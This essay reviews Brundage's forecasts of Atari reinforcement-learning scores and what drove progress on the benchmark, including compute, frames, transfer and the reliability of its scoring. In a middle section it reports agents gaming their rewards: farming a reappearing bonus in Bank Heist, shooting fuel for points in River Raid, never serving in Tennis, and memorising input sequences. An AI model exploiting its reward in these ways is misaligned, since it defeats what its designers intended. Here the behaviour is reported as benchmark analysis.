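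Ape-X learns from far more play than Rainbow. Horgan and colleagues describe 360 copies of the agent playing the same game at once, each with a different tendency to try random moves. The copies store their experiences in a shared memory. A single learner repeatedly picks out the most surprising ones, uses them to improve the network, and sends the improved network back to the copies. In five days, this produces 22.8 billion frames for one game, or about twelve years of play at normal speed. Rainbow trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

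Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best results but objected to treating them as a continuation of the earlier ones. He told Brundage that comparing it with older agents, which used much less computing power, was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in the technology. He thought that, with computing power held equal, all three forecasts of Atari scores had failed. The high mean scores reported in 2017 also came from agents trained on around 300 million frames, more than the usual 100 or 200 million.

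The older results support Bellemare. Horgan and colleagues report that DQN, the 172% agent of Wang and colleagues, and Rainbow each trained on 200 million frames with one GPU for about ten days. The trend up to spring 2016 therefore came from better algorithms on a constant budget. On that budget, the median score rose by 93 percentage points between early 2015 and spring 2016, but by only 51 in the next year and a half. The progress Brundage had extrapolated was slowing, and Ape-X made up the shortfall by training on 114 times as many frames.

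Brundage, however, had forecast the best score and set no limit on computing power. Anyone forecasting what AI systems will be able to do next year has good reason to take into account the larger computers researchers will use to build them. Extra machines also help only if somebody finds a way to use them, and Bellemare granted that there was a case for making these methods work on large distributed systems.

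Both readings are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Brundage's 2015 paper had already recommended keeping them apart. Following that advice, he would have published one forecast for a fixed budget and another for any budget. The any-budget forecast would have been right. The fixed-budget forecast, at 300% or more, would have been at least 77 points too high. A forecast of no change from ACER's 190% would have been closer, at 33 points too low.

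He also didn't specify the starting condition this time, and from human starts Ape-X had a median of 358%, which is inside the range of 300 to 500% but below 400%. Nor did he say whether agents could be tuned separately for each game. In his review he explained that he had meant agents with one set of settings for all games, and he excluded UNREAL on that ground. Yet the trend he had extended in his January 2017 graph included UNREAL's tuned score, since he argued there that only the higher of the two new results counted. If tuned agents were allowed, the 331% that Horgan and colleagues list for UNREAL, an agent from 2016, would already have been above the lower limit of his forecast for 2017.

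### The Brier score

Brundage published an overall Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by always forecasting 50%. He averaged twelve squared errors, including one from a sub-forecast that he had marked as not counting. The sub-forecast gave a 60% chance that the two techniques he had named would contribute to the transfer learning result, and it didn't count because that result never came. Leaving out its squared error of 0.36 reduces the total to 2.32 for eleven forecasts, and the score to 0.21.

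That average hides a large difference between the forecasts he read off a graph and the rest:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All twelve terms, as published | 0.22 |
| The eleven that count | 0.21 |
| The three Atari scores | 0.12 |
| The other eight | 0.25 |
| The three Atari scores, at equal compute | 0.45 |

The three forecasts of Atari scores average (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.12, the best possible result for the probabilities he gave. The other eight did no better than guessing, even though he later called two of them, on human-level AI and AlphaGo, freebies. The remaining six average 0.33.

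If Bellemare's standard of equal compute applies, all three Atari forecasts are false. Their squared errors become 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36, with an average of about 0.45. That is far worse than guessing, and it makes the forecasts from trends the worst of the set.

Counting three forecasts is also generous, because two of them overlap. One put the median between 400 and 500% and the other between 300 and 500%, so the narrower forecast could not come true without the wider one, and the single Ape-X result settled both. The good score of 0.12 is therefore based on two outcomes, the median and the mean, which both summarize results on the same games.

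Brundage's score of about 0.21 is only a little better than 0.25, but it is close to the 0.19 he could have expected on average if his probabilities had been exactly right. Most of them were between 60 and 70%, and even a well-judged 60% forecast is wrong two times in five. Seven of the eleven forecasts came true, compared with the 7.75 his probabilities implied, so he was only a little overconfident. A single doubtful verdict could also have changed the score. It would have been 0.19 if the StarCraft bot had finished one place higher, and 0.25 if Bellemare had kept to his first estimate for A3C and Brundage had accepted it.

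The one comparison with other people's forecasts comes from Levermore (2023), *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, which graded AI researchers' median answers about when machines would manage various narrow tasks. The researchers also scored 0.21, but the questions differed, so the tie doesn't show that they and Brundage were equally good. Levermore calculated that the researchers would have scored 0.26 if their expected waiting times had all been one and a half times as long. On those questions, then, 0.05 separated a fairly good record from one no better than guessing.

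### What Brundage learned from the errors

All of Brundage's wrong forecasts overestimated progress. He took this as a reason to lower his expectations somewhat, but part of the pattern comes from how he worded the forecasts. A forecast that some agent will score over 120% can be wrong only if progress is too slow, whereas his ranges for the Atari scores could have been too high or too low.

He also noticed that he did better in areas he knew well, such as Atari, than in unfamiliar ones, such as speech recognition. Montezuma's Revenge doesn't fit this explanation well, since it is an Atari game and he was 70% confident about it.

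The difference that mattered most to him was the source of the forecasts. Those based on quantitative trends had done well, which left him impressed with "the power of simple extrapolations", although the review as a whole made him less confident in his own forecasts and other people's. Simple extrapolation works for the best reported scores but fails when results are compared at equal compute. His explanation for the wrong forecasts doesn't depend on how computing power is counted. On speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge, he had deferred to a few experts who were optimistic about AI. He suspected that he heard from such people too often, since many of those who worry about AI's effects on society do so because they expect it to advance quickly. On transfer learning, he had relied on how excited the field was. He came to think that excitement is a poor guide to what will be solved next,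 because researchers are often drawn to problems by their difficulty.

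## Do scores on many games measure cross-domain learning?

An agent could reach a high median score on 57 games because it learns quickly and applies what it learns in one game to the next, or because it has practised each game separately for weeks. The more the first explanation is true, the more we can learn about general AI from Brundage's forecasts.

### The case for games as a test of generality

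A large set of games is hard to cheat on. Testing on held-back games had already exposed the weakness of the DISCO method, and Bellemare and colleagues proposed making the procedure stricter. Ideally, researchers would run a finished method on the held-back games only once and not change it afterwards.

*General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015) proposes a replacement for the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Programs that won Turing test contests relied on prepared conversational tricks, so the contests did little to advance AI. In the proposed test, a program plays a varied set of video games that are not announced beforehand. It gets only the pictures and sounds a human player would get and uses the same controls. It has to work out the aim of each game and recognise when it is making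 progress. The paper suggests calling a program human-level if its average ranking across the games is better than that of half the human players.

A programmer can write special tricks for one game or for twenty, but not for every game in the huge library of existing ones. If a benchmark's organisers draw games at random from that library, the only practical way to do well is to be good at learning games in general.

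This argument depends on the games being numerous and unannounced, and the games in the Atari benchmark are neither. Researchers have known for years which games it includes. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, warn that with only about 60 games available, researchers may fit their methods to that set. Some researchers choose an agent's settings based on its results on all the games, and others choose them separately for each game. An Atari agent also receives the score directly. Lehman and Miikkulainen would allow this only as a temporary aid in early versions of the test, because the program then doesn't have to discover what counts as progress.

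They also warn that if researchers keep breaking a general test into easier contests, they may win those contests with methods that have little to do with general AI. They point to chess, where people once believed that a program would need human-level AI to play as well as a person, until programs did so by brute-force search.

### Chollet's objection: skill can be bought

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he traces the practice to Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A rival idea, associated with John McCarthy, is that AI should handle tasks it has "never seen" and that nobody has prepared it for. Most benchmarks fit Minsky's definition, since they measure how well a system performs but not how it came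 to perform that well.

Chollet argues that, besides the ability to learn, skill depends heavily on prior knowledge, including whatever the designers built into the system, and on experience, such as training data or hours of practice. With enough of either, experimenters can give even a system that learns very poorly as much skill as they like. Its score then reveals little about how it would cope with something new.

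We overlook this because of how people acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have let them learn many other things. But programmers may have given a chess program its skill. In that case, Chollet says, the intelligence was in the programmers' work, and it is a mistake to look for it in the program.

Chollet argues that high skill at a single task never demonstrated intelligence in a machine, unless the task itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range of other tasks. He therefore rejects the common complaint that critics move the goalposts when they call a task easy as soon as a machine can do it. For the same reason, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. A fair measurement has to account for how wide the range of tasks is, how far they differ from what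 the system has met before, and how much prior knowledge and experience it used.

In the first experiments with the Arcade Learning Environment, a beginner who had never played an Atari game averaged 6,087 points over five games of H.E.R.O. The best of Bellemare and colleagues' learning agents averaged 6,459, but it had practised the game 5,000 times, about a thousand times as much as the beginner. The comparison is unfair to the agent in one respect, because the beginner already knew a great deal about walls, enemies and falling, so Chollet wants to count prior knowledge as well as practice.

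Later agents practised for far longer. Most played each game non-stop for weeks, and Ape-X for years. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, ran a small experiment that shows how much extra play can help. They trained Rainbow-IQN, an improved version of Rainbow, in two ways. In one, a single copy of the agent played the game. In the other, ten copies played at once and supplied about six times as much experience, with the same number of learning updates.

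| Game | One copy playing | Ten copies playing |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 28,015 | 274,491 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,091 | 9,901 |
| Space Invaders | 7,385 | 24,183 |

They tried only these three games, and ten copies may have produced more varied experience as well as more of it. But the learning method was the same in both columns, and the score in Asterix rose almost tenfold.

The Atari scores still have some value despite Chollet's objection. Training one method afresh on 57 different games comes close to the exception he allows, since the task is to acquire many skills. But higher scores show more efficient learning only if the amount of practice stays fixed. It did in the results up to spring 2016, so the newer agents of that period gained more skill from the same amount of experience. Ape-X's higher score came with far more practice, so it isn't evidence of more efficient learning.

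Atari 100k, a later benchmark, tests how efficiently agents learn by limiting them to 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games.

### What else affects the scores

Even with the amount of practice held fixed, an agent can get a high score without playing well in any general sense. The easiest way is to memorise a winning sequence of button presses and ignore the screen. Machado and colleagues tested how well this could work with an algorithm they called the Brute. It records every sequence of moves it has tried, repeats the best one, and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one.

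The Brute and DQN each trained for 50 million frames on five games, first normally and then with "sticky actions", which give the console a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This is a small disturbance for a player who watches the screen, but it ruins a memorised sequence.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
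|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. So a high average over many Atari games did not by itself show that an agent could react to what was happening.

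DQN's scores barely changed in this test. When Machado and colleagues extended it to 60 games, DQN scored lower than in earlier publications on only three. DQN had learned to respond to the screen, although the usual tests could not have proved it. According to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still do well from no-op starts and human starts, the two conditions used for the scores in Brundage's forecasts.

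Later agents may have depended more on favourable rules. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions and removed two aids its designers had given it: a training signal that treated the loss of a life as the end of the game, and a list of the buttons that have any effect in each game. Rainbow's median score fell by more than a third. The drop was nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow when both played under the same rules. Toromanoff and colleagues made all the changes at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from memorising.

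They also questioned the human reference, because the tester whose scores define 100% was far from the best human player. They collected the world records for 58 games and found that the median record is about 4,400% on the usual scale, compared with roughly 200% for Rainbow. They then defined a new scale on which random play is 0% and the world record is 100%. On that scale, Rainbow-IQN, the best agent they tested, had a median of 3.1% and beat the record in four games.

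These figures undermine the claim that such agents were superhuman, but they are a weaker objection to using the scores to measure progress. An agent that doubles its lead over random play in a game doubles its percentage on either scale. World records are also an odd standard for generality. Each is the best result anyone has registered for one game, sometimes after several hours of play, and a person who played all 58 games would presumably fall far short of most of them.

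Toromanoff and colleagues attribute the low scores to how the agent pursued rewards. In Bowling, it learned to avoid strikes because its training counted every reward as at most one point, so knocking the pins down one at a time earned more than knocking them all down together. Researchers cap rewards this way so that the same settings will work in games with very different scoring, but in Bowling the cap made the agent play badly. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that kept reappearing and collected it until time ran out. In River Raid, it shot the fuel containers for points instead of picking them up to keep flying. Machado and colleagues had warned that an agent can raise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a person would consider the point of the game.

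Chance also affects scores. Training is partly random, so the same algorithm scores differently each time, and researchers seldom train it more than a few times because each run takes so much computing. Five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days on one GPU. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of chance by running five published algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100k. They then drew groups of runs from each hundred, as small as those in published papers, and calculated the median score for each group.

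The medians varied so much that a reliable estimate needed 50 to 100 runs, but most papers had used three or five. Even with 100 runs, comparing an algorithm with itself could produce an apparent difference of 20%. Some published rankings were probably wrong. The algorithm CURL had a higher published median than an older one, DER, but the CURL researchers had reported the best score reached during training and the DER researchers the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored both in the same way, DER scored higher. They recommend publishing a range instead of a single number, and replacing the median with the average of the middle half of all runs, which varies less.

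Noise this large can't explain the overall rise from DQN's 79% to Ape-X's 434%, but it does make small differences between agents hard to trust, such as the 18 points between Wang and colleagues' agent and ACER. Atari 100k may be noisier than the usual benchmark because training is so short. But Toromanoff and colleagues trained for the full 200 million frames and still found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points on their scale between repeated runs on 14 games, when only 0.3 points separated Rainbow from Rainbow-IQN.

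### Is there a general factor in game scores?

Psychologists face a similar problem with people, since no single test measures general intelligence. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on the others. He attributed this to a general factor, an underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tasks. If game-playing agents have some general ability, those that score well on one game should usually score well on others.

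Scores on many Atari games do measure cross-domain learning. *Atari-5* used published results for 62 algorithms to find the five games that best predict an algorithm's median score over all 57 games: Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Scores on these five predict the median to within about 10%, compared with about 27% for Name This Game alone. They also account for 71.5% of the variation in scores across the whole set, measured on a logarithmic scale so that games with enormous scores don't dominate.

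Some of this overlap comes from games that are nearly the same. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, the two most closely correlated, are both maze games with very similar rules. The prediction also worked poorly for games that need something unusual from an agent, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where points are hard to find. Similarly, algorithms that did well on several other games tended to do worse on Skiing, where the whole score comes at the end.

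The 62 algorithms also differed greatly in how much training they had received. The number of training frames used to get the best results grew more than a thousandfold in the five years after DQN. If one algorithm gets a hundred times as much training as another on every game, it will probably do better on most of them, and scores on different games will correlate whether or not either algorithm is good at learning.

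The result was very different in a competition where the programs had never seen the games. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) analysed 23 programs from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition. They played 49 simple games with five levels each, for 245 tasks in total, and tried each task five times. The programs received a description of the current position, so they did not need to interpret a screen, and they could use a simulator to try out moves in advance.

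The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and a single factor explained 22% of the variation. By comparison, the average correlation in one of Spearman's studies was 0.47 among people of normal ability and 0.78 among people of low ability. Hernández-Orallo concluded that even the best programs were not really general-purpose players, because they tended to win different games. The correlations may be weak partly because of noise, since there were 23 programs and only five attempts at each task. Still, the general factor almost disappeared in this competition, which was much closer than Atari to the test that Lehman and Miikkulainen had in mind.

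Correlations describe a whole population of agents. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, wanted to measure how general each agent was. (They cite Brundage's forecasts as an example of how people use Atari results to discuss progress.) They began with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of pupils from the same table of right and wrong answers. In the version they used, the probability that an agent succeeds at a game is

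1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the game's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the game separates strong agents from weak ones. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If a is 2, the chance is 88% for an agent one unit above the difficulty and 12% for an agent one unit below it. If a is negative, stronger agents are less likely to succeed, which suggests that the game is a flawed test.

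They applied this to about 40 techniques, counting a success whenever a technique matched or beat the human reference. After they removed the games that every technique passed or every technique failed, 41 remained. Discrimination was positive for 37 of them, all except Venture, Centipede, Video Pinball and Tennis. In Tennis, an agent can avoid losing points by never serving, so a weak agent that does this may outscore a better one that tries to play. Apart from these four games, the Atari set seems to measure some common ability.

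Generality needed a separate definition because an agent can have a good average even if its results are uneven. People still regard a calculator as general if it fails only on numbers too long for its display, but not if it can multiply only even numbers. Similarly, an agent is general if it succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. Generality was measured by grouping the games by difficulty and calculating how much an agent's results varied within each group, with less variation indicating greater generality.

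Ability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.16 on Atari and −0.03 in the video game competition. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found this reassuring because it means agents had not improved by specialising in a few kinds of game. But it also means the better agents were no more general than the worse ones. Brundage forecast a median that measures ability in this sense, so its rise is not evidence that agents were becoming more general.

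If agents differ in a general ability, their scores on different games should be correlated, at least if the games are neither too easy nor too hard to show the difference. But correlated scores can have other causes. Suppose several companies each hire programmers to write a separate program for every Atari game. The company with the most programmers would probably do best on nearly all the games and the company with the fewest would do worst, so the scores would correlate strongly even though none of the programs could learn anything. Hernández-Orallo discusses a similar design, the "big switch", which recognises the kind of problem it faces and passes it to a specialised part. He points out that nobody could build a separate part for every task if the range of tasks were wide enough, but 57 games is not a very wide range. The general factor that researchers look for in language models'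 scores is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Agents that meet new games

Training an agent on some games and testing it on others is a more direct way to find out whether learning carries over. Most Atari researchers never did this. Machado and colleagues listed transfer learning among the benchmark's open problems in 2017, although the games offer obvious opportunities for it. In both Space Invaders and Demon Attack, for example, a spaceship at the bottom of the screen shoots at enemies above, so practice at one should make the other faster to learn. The attempts at transfer that Machado and colleagues knew of covered about a dozen games, most of them similar, and generally started from a network that was already expert at one of them. Transfer can also make an agent worse at the new task.

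Training one agent on all the games together goes a step further than training a separate agent for each. DeepMind's IMPALA did this with 57 games in 2018, and PopArt later improved on it, but neither held out any games for testing. Their results show that one network can store the skills for many games, but don't show whether it could use those skills in a game it hadn't trained on.

Two research teams held some games out of training in 2022. Google researchers trained their multi-game decision transformers, single networks that learn from recordings of play, on 41 Atari games and held out five. DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks, which ranged from Atari games to captioning pictures and moving a robot arm, and held out four, including the Atari game Boxing. Both teams gave their networks some further training on each new task before testing them, so the tests measured whether the earlier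 training helped the networks learn faster. Gato's earlier training gave it no advantage on Boxing.

OpenAI's Procgen benchmark, released in 2019, has 16 games, each of which can generate a practically unlimited number of levels. An agent trains on a fixed set of levels and is then tested on new ones from the same game. Agents often needed hundreds of training levels before they did well on new ones. Procgen can therefore show whether an agent has merely memorised its training levels, but it doesn't test whether skill at one game helps with another.

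The most ambitious of these agents, described in *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025), works in modern commercial games. The team started from Gemini, a model already trained on a vast amount of text and images. They trained it further on the same kind of data mixed with recordings of play, mostly by people, in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. The agent sees the same video as a player, acts through the keyboard and mouse, and takes instructions from a user in ordinary language.

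The team measured the agent's performance in two games absent from the play recordings: ASKA, a Viking survival game released in June 2024, and Minecraft. In Minecraft, the agent attempted 50 combat, mining and crafting tasks, each from 15 different starting set-ups. The team also observed it, without scoring it, in The Gunk, a story-driven adventure, and in photorealistic worlds generated by another AI system, Genie 3. They report robust generalisation to these new environments. They contrast this with earlier agents that learned from scratch, as the Atari agents did, and mostly failed outside the settings they had trained in.

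It is debatable how new the games were to the agent. ASKA involves gathering resources, crafting tools, building and fighting, all of which the agent had practised elsewhere. The recordings of play did not include Minecraft, but people have written a great deal about the game, and Gemini had learned a lot about it. The team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could turn that knowledge into action. Going from reading about a game to playing it is real transfer. But in Chollet's terms, Gemini's training gave the agent a large and unmeasured amount of prior knowledge, so the result can't show how efficiently the agent learns. The agent also receives instructions, so it doesn't have to work out what the game is about, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires players to do so in games they have never seen.

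SIMA 2 can also teach itself in a new environment. One copy of Gemini sets it tasks, another judges its attempts, and the agent trains on the results. An agent that improves this way in an unfamiliar game uses what it learned in other domains to learn in a new one, which is a direct example of cross-domain learning.

| Agent or benchmark | Training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Atari score | each game separately | no games |
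| IMPALA and PopArt | 57 Atari games together | no games |
| Multi-game decision transformers | recordings of 41 Atari games | five Atari games, with some further training on each |
| Gato | 604 tasks | four tasks, including Boxing, with some further training on each |
| Procgen | a fixed set of levels in one game | other levels of the same game |
| SIMA 2 | three research environments and seven commercial games | ASKA, Minecraft, The Gunk and worlds made by Genie 3 |

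Only tests on unseen games fully justify the phrase "cross-domain learning". Training one agent on every game shows that it can play in many domains, but not that learning in one helps it in another. The separately trained agents behind Brundage's graph provide even less evidence, since only their learning method is general. Brundage did call the scores a partial measure, but the ones he could extrapolate came from the training set-up that provides the least evidence of generality. When he made his forecasts, there was no comparable record of scores on unseen games.

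## What drove the Atari trend, and how far could it be extended?

The best median score on the 57 Atari games kept rising after 2017, the year Brundage had forecast. It more than quadrupled in 2018 but barely changed in 2019, and in 2020 researchers turned to other measures. The table lists the best scores and how much play each one took. Most of the later figures come from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) and *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021). Dorner collected dates, training times and scores from published papers.

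| Date | Agent | Median | Frames per game | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | DQN | 79% | 200 million | 9.5 days, one GPU |
| Late 2015 | Agent of Wang and colleagues | 172% | 200 million | about 10 days, one GPU |
| Late 2016 | ACER | about 190% | – | – |
| Late 2017 | Ape-X | 434% | 22.8 billion | 5 days, one GPU and hundreds of processor cores |
| September 2018 | R2D2 | 1,921% | 37.5 billion | 5 days, one GPU and hundreds of processor cores |
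| November 2019 | MuZero | 2,041% | 20 billion | 12 hours, tens of Google's TPU chips |
| March 2020 | Agent57 (not a record) | 1,933% | 90 billion | – |

R2D2 kept Ape-X's arrangement of many players and one learner, and gave the agent a memory of what it had seen earlier in the game. MuZero plans ahead by learning a model of the game and using it to search through imagined sequences of moves. The model predicts only what matters for choosing a move: the points it will earn, how good the resulting position is and which action looks best. The same algorithm matched DeepMind's AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had.

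An exponential curve fits this record better over the whole period than any straight line. A line through DQN and Ape-X rises by about 10 percentage points a month and reaches roughly 530% in September 2018, when R2D2 scored 1,921%. From DQN to MuZero, the record doubled about every 12 months, which is also Dorner's estimate.

But the curve is right only on average. An exponential through DQN and Ape-X gives about 680% for September 2018 and doesn't reach R2D2's score until the middle of 2020. R2D2 achieved that score in September 2018, 21 months early, and the record then rose by only 6% in the next 14 months. Progress also stalled in 2016. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up most of the easy improvements in 2015 and needed a new idea to find more. That idea came in 2017, with algorithms that predict the whole range of scores an action might lead to instead of just the average,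 and several improvements followed quickly.

### Experience, computing power and algorithms

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) attributes advances in AI to better algorithms, more data and more computing power. For an Atari agent, the data are frames of play. Between DQN and Agent57, the largest number of frames per game grew 450-fold, from 39 days of play to almost 48 years, doubling about every seven months. Training didn't take any longer, because the computers processed frames much faster. MuZero processed 1,900 times as many frames per second as DQN.

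Dorner estimated how much of the rise came from training on more frames by comparing the overall record with the record among agents that trained on exactly 200 million frames. The overall record doubled every 12 months, and the 200-million-frame record doubled every 23 months. So roughly half of the exponential growth came from more frames, and the other half came from better algorithms and more computation on each frame. Both rates are uncertain because they are based on few records.

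MuZero's own results suggest a different split. Schrittwieser and colleagues also built MuZero Reanalyze, which uses its latest network to learn more from old games. It reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, while the main version reached 2,041% with 20 billion, so a hundred times as much play multiplied the score by 2.8. MuZero Reanalyze scored 9.3 times as high as DQN with the same amount of play. On a logarithmic scale, experience then accounts for about a third of the rise from DQN to the main version, and everything else for two-thirds. Everything else includes a great deal of computing power, since MuZero Reanalyze trained for as many steps as the main version and reused each frame far more often.

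The gains can't be divided exactly among the inputs, because the inputs depend on each other. Dorner doubts that DQN would have improved at all with billions of frames, so the extra play helped only algorithms that could use it. Hernandez and Brown found that gains from algorithms and hardware multiply in image recognition too. Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, by a factor of 44. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have made each unit of computation 11 times cheaper over the same period. Together, these gains would make matching AlexNet about 480 times cheaper.

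When a total is the product of several inputs, one input can stall without slowing the total, as long as another speeds up. That happened in 2017, when progress on a fixed budget was slowing and Ape-X made up the difference with more play. The trend continues only while people keep increasing at least one input, so extending it assumes that the spending behind it will keep growing. Hernandez and Brown cite an economic study which found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They think rising investment was probably important for algorithmic progress in AI as well; private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018.

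The growth in training experience on Atari could not have lasted much longer. Five more years of doubling every seven months would have required 34 trillion frames per game, or about 18,000 years of play. Even at MuZero's speed, training on a single game would have taken more than two years.

### What the median hid

MuZero beat the human reference in 51 games and R2D2 in 52. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) points out that they often learned nothing in the others. The median doesn't reflect these failures. Many of these games give out points so rarely that an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn the first one, and progress on them was very different from the curve for the median. The table combines Rainbow's scores from *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* with scores from *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020).

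| Game | Human | Rainbow (2017) | RND (2018) | Never Give Up (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 384 | 10,100 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −3 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 4,234 | 8,700 | 100,000 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 5.5 | 1,900 | 1,700 |

Random network distillation (RND) gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. One network, whose weights are random and never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers. Its error is larger on screens it has seldom seen, so the error can serve as the bonus. An agent using RND scored more than twice the human reference on Montezuma's Revenge. Brundage had expected a score above 120% by the end of 2017, and it came less than a year late.

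RND did not help with Pitfall!, however. Its bonus fades as a screen becomes familiar, so the agent then has no reason to cross familiar rooms to reach new ones. Go-Explore, published in 2019, tackled this problem. As *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* describes it, the agent remembers the places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. After it finds a good route, a second stage trains a network to imitate that route reliably. Go-Explore did very well on games with rare rewards but failed on several ordinary ones, including Breakout and Boxing.

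Never Give Up solved the problem of fading bonuses with a memory that starts empty in every game. The bonus for a situation is roughly 1/√n, where n counts the similar situations the agent has already met in that game. The first visit earns the full bonus, the fourth earns half and the hundredth a tenth. The count resets in the next game, so the agent again earns a bonus for crossing rooms it has seen before. RND's slower signal multiplies the bonus by up to five when a situation is also new across the agent's whole training. The network learns 32 styles of play at once, ranging from playing only for points to giving the bonus a large weight. In tests, it uses the points-only style.

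In Pitfall! the agent crossed 14 rooms before it earned any reward. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, it was the first to score there without human demonstrations, hand-crafted features or the ability to manipulate the game's state. Yet its median over all 57 games was 1,354%, well below R2D2's, so it would have looked like a step backwards on Brundage's graph.

A few games were hard because the agent has to connect a bad result with a mistake made long before. In Skiing, the player must pass through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds, but the agent gets its score only at the end. Learning agents normally discount future rewards by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.997, the highest that Never Give Up used, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 5% of its value; with 0.9999, it counts for 90%. The higher factor lets an agent beat the human reference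 in Skiing but makes learning unstable when used for every game.

Agent57 therefore adjusts its curiosity and discount factor as it learns. A simple controller tries different combinations of the two and uses those that have recently earned the most points in the game at hand. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also gave the agent separate networks for predicting points and bonuses, because a single network learned poorly when the two differed greatly in size. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games. It did so in 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing.

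At the fifth percentile, close to its worst games, Agent57 scored 117%, while MuZero scored 0.03%. MuZero still had the higher median. (*Agent57* lists it as 2,382%, not the 2,041% that Schrittwieser and colleagues reported, which is another sign of how loosely these figures are fixed.)

An average over many games can rise smoothly even if each game is solved in one jump, as long as the jumps come at different times. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance of solving each of 57 games in a given year, independently of the others. It would be hard to predict which games they would solve, but in most years the total would be between 8 and 14. Hernandez and Brown partly explain a very regular trend in optimisation software this way. The software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, measured on 1,892 problems of varying difficulty.

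Atari games are not fully independent, because one idea can raise scores in dozens of them at once. That is why the median score could more than quadruple with R2D2. It is also why the median was easier to forecast than the score on Montezuma's Revenge, but harder than the steady early results suggested.

### From high scores to fast learning

After Agent57, the number of games above the human reference could not rise further, but the median score could, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wrote that their result "by no means marks the end of Atari research". In 2021, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* counted at least 35 games in which no leading agent had beaten the human world record. But it objected to agents that needed the equivalent of 50 years of play, and recommended a limit of 200 million frames. Brundage had suggested in 2017 that forecasters could switch to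 learning speed when scores reached a ceiling, but researchers switched before the median had reached one.

Scores kept rising under the 200-million-frame limit. MuZero Reanalyze reached 731% in November 2019, and GDI-H³ reached 1,146% in 2021, according to the same review, whose author had helped develop GDI-H³. If scores had doubled every 23 months from 731%, they would have reached about 1,300% by June 2021, when the GDI paper appeared. So although the record without a frame limit did not rise, the trend at a fixed amount of play roughly continued.

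Dorner measured learning speed the other way round, by fixing the score and counting the frames needed to reach it. If one agent needs 200 million frames to reach DQN's median and a later one needs 100 million, sample efficiency has doubled. Using the training curves in published papers, Dorner estimated how long each doubling took for four target scores:

| Target: the final median of | Doubling time |
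|---|---|
| DQN | 11 months |
| Double DQN | 10 months |
| Agent with the dueling network | 15 months |
| C51 | 18 months |

The estimate for DQN's score is fairly reliable, since other ways of fitting the curve give between 8 and 12 months. For C51's score, the same methods give from about 1 to 43 months, because the record changed only once in three years. The best result for sample efficiency at the time of the study was from 2018, so progress may already have slowed.

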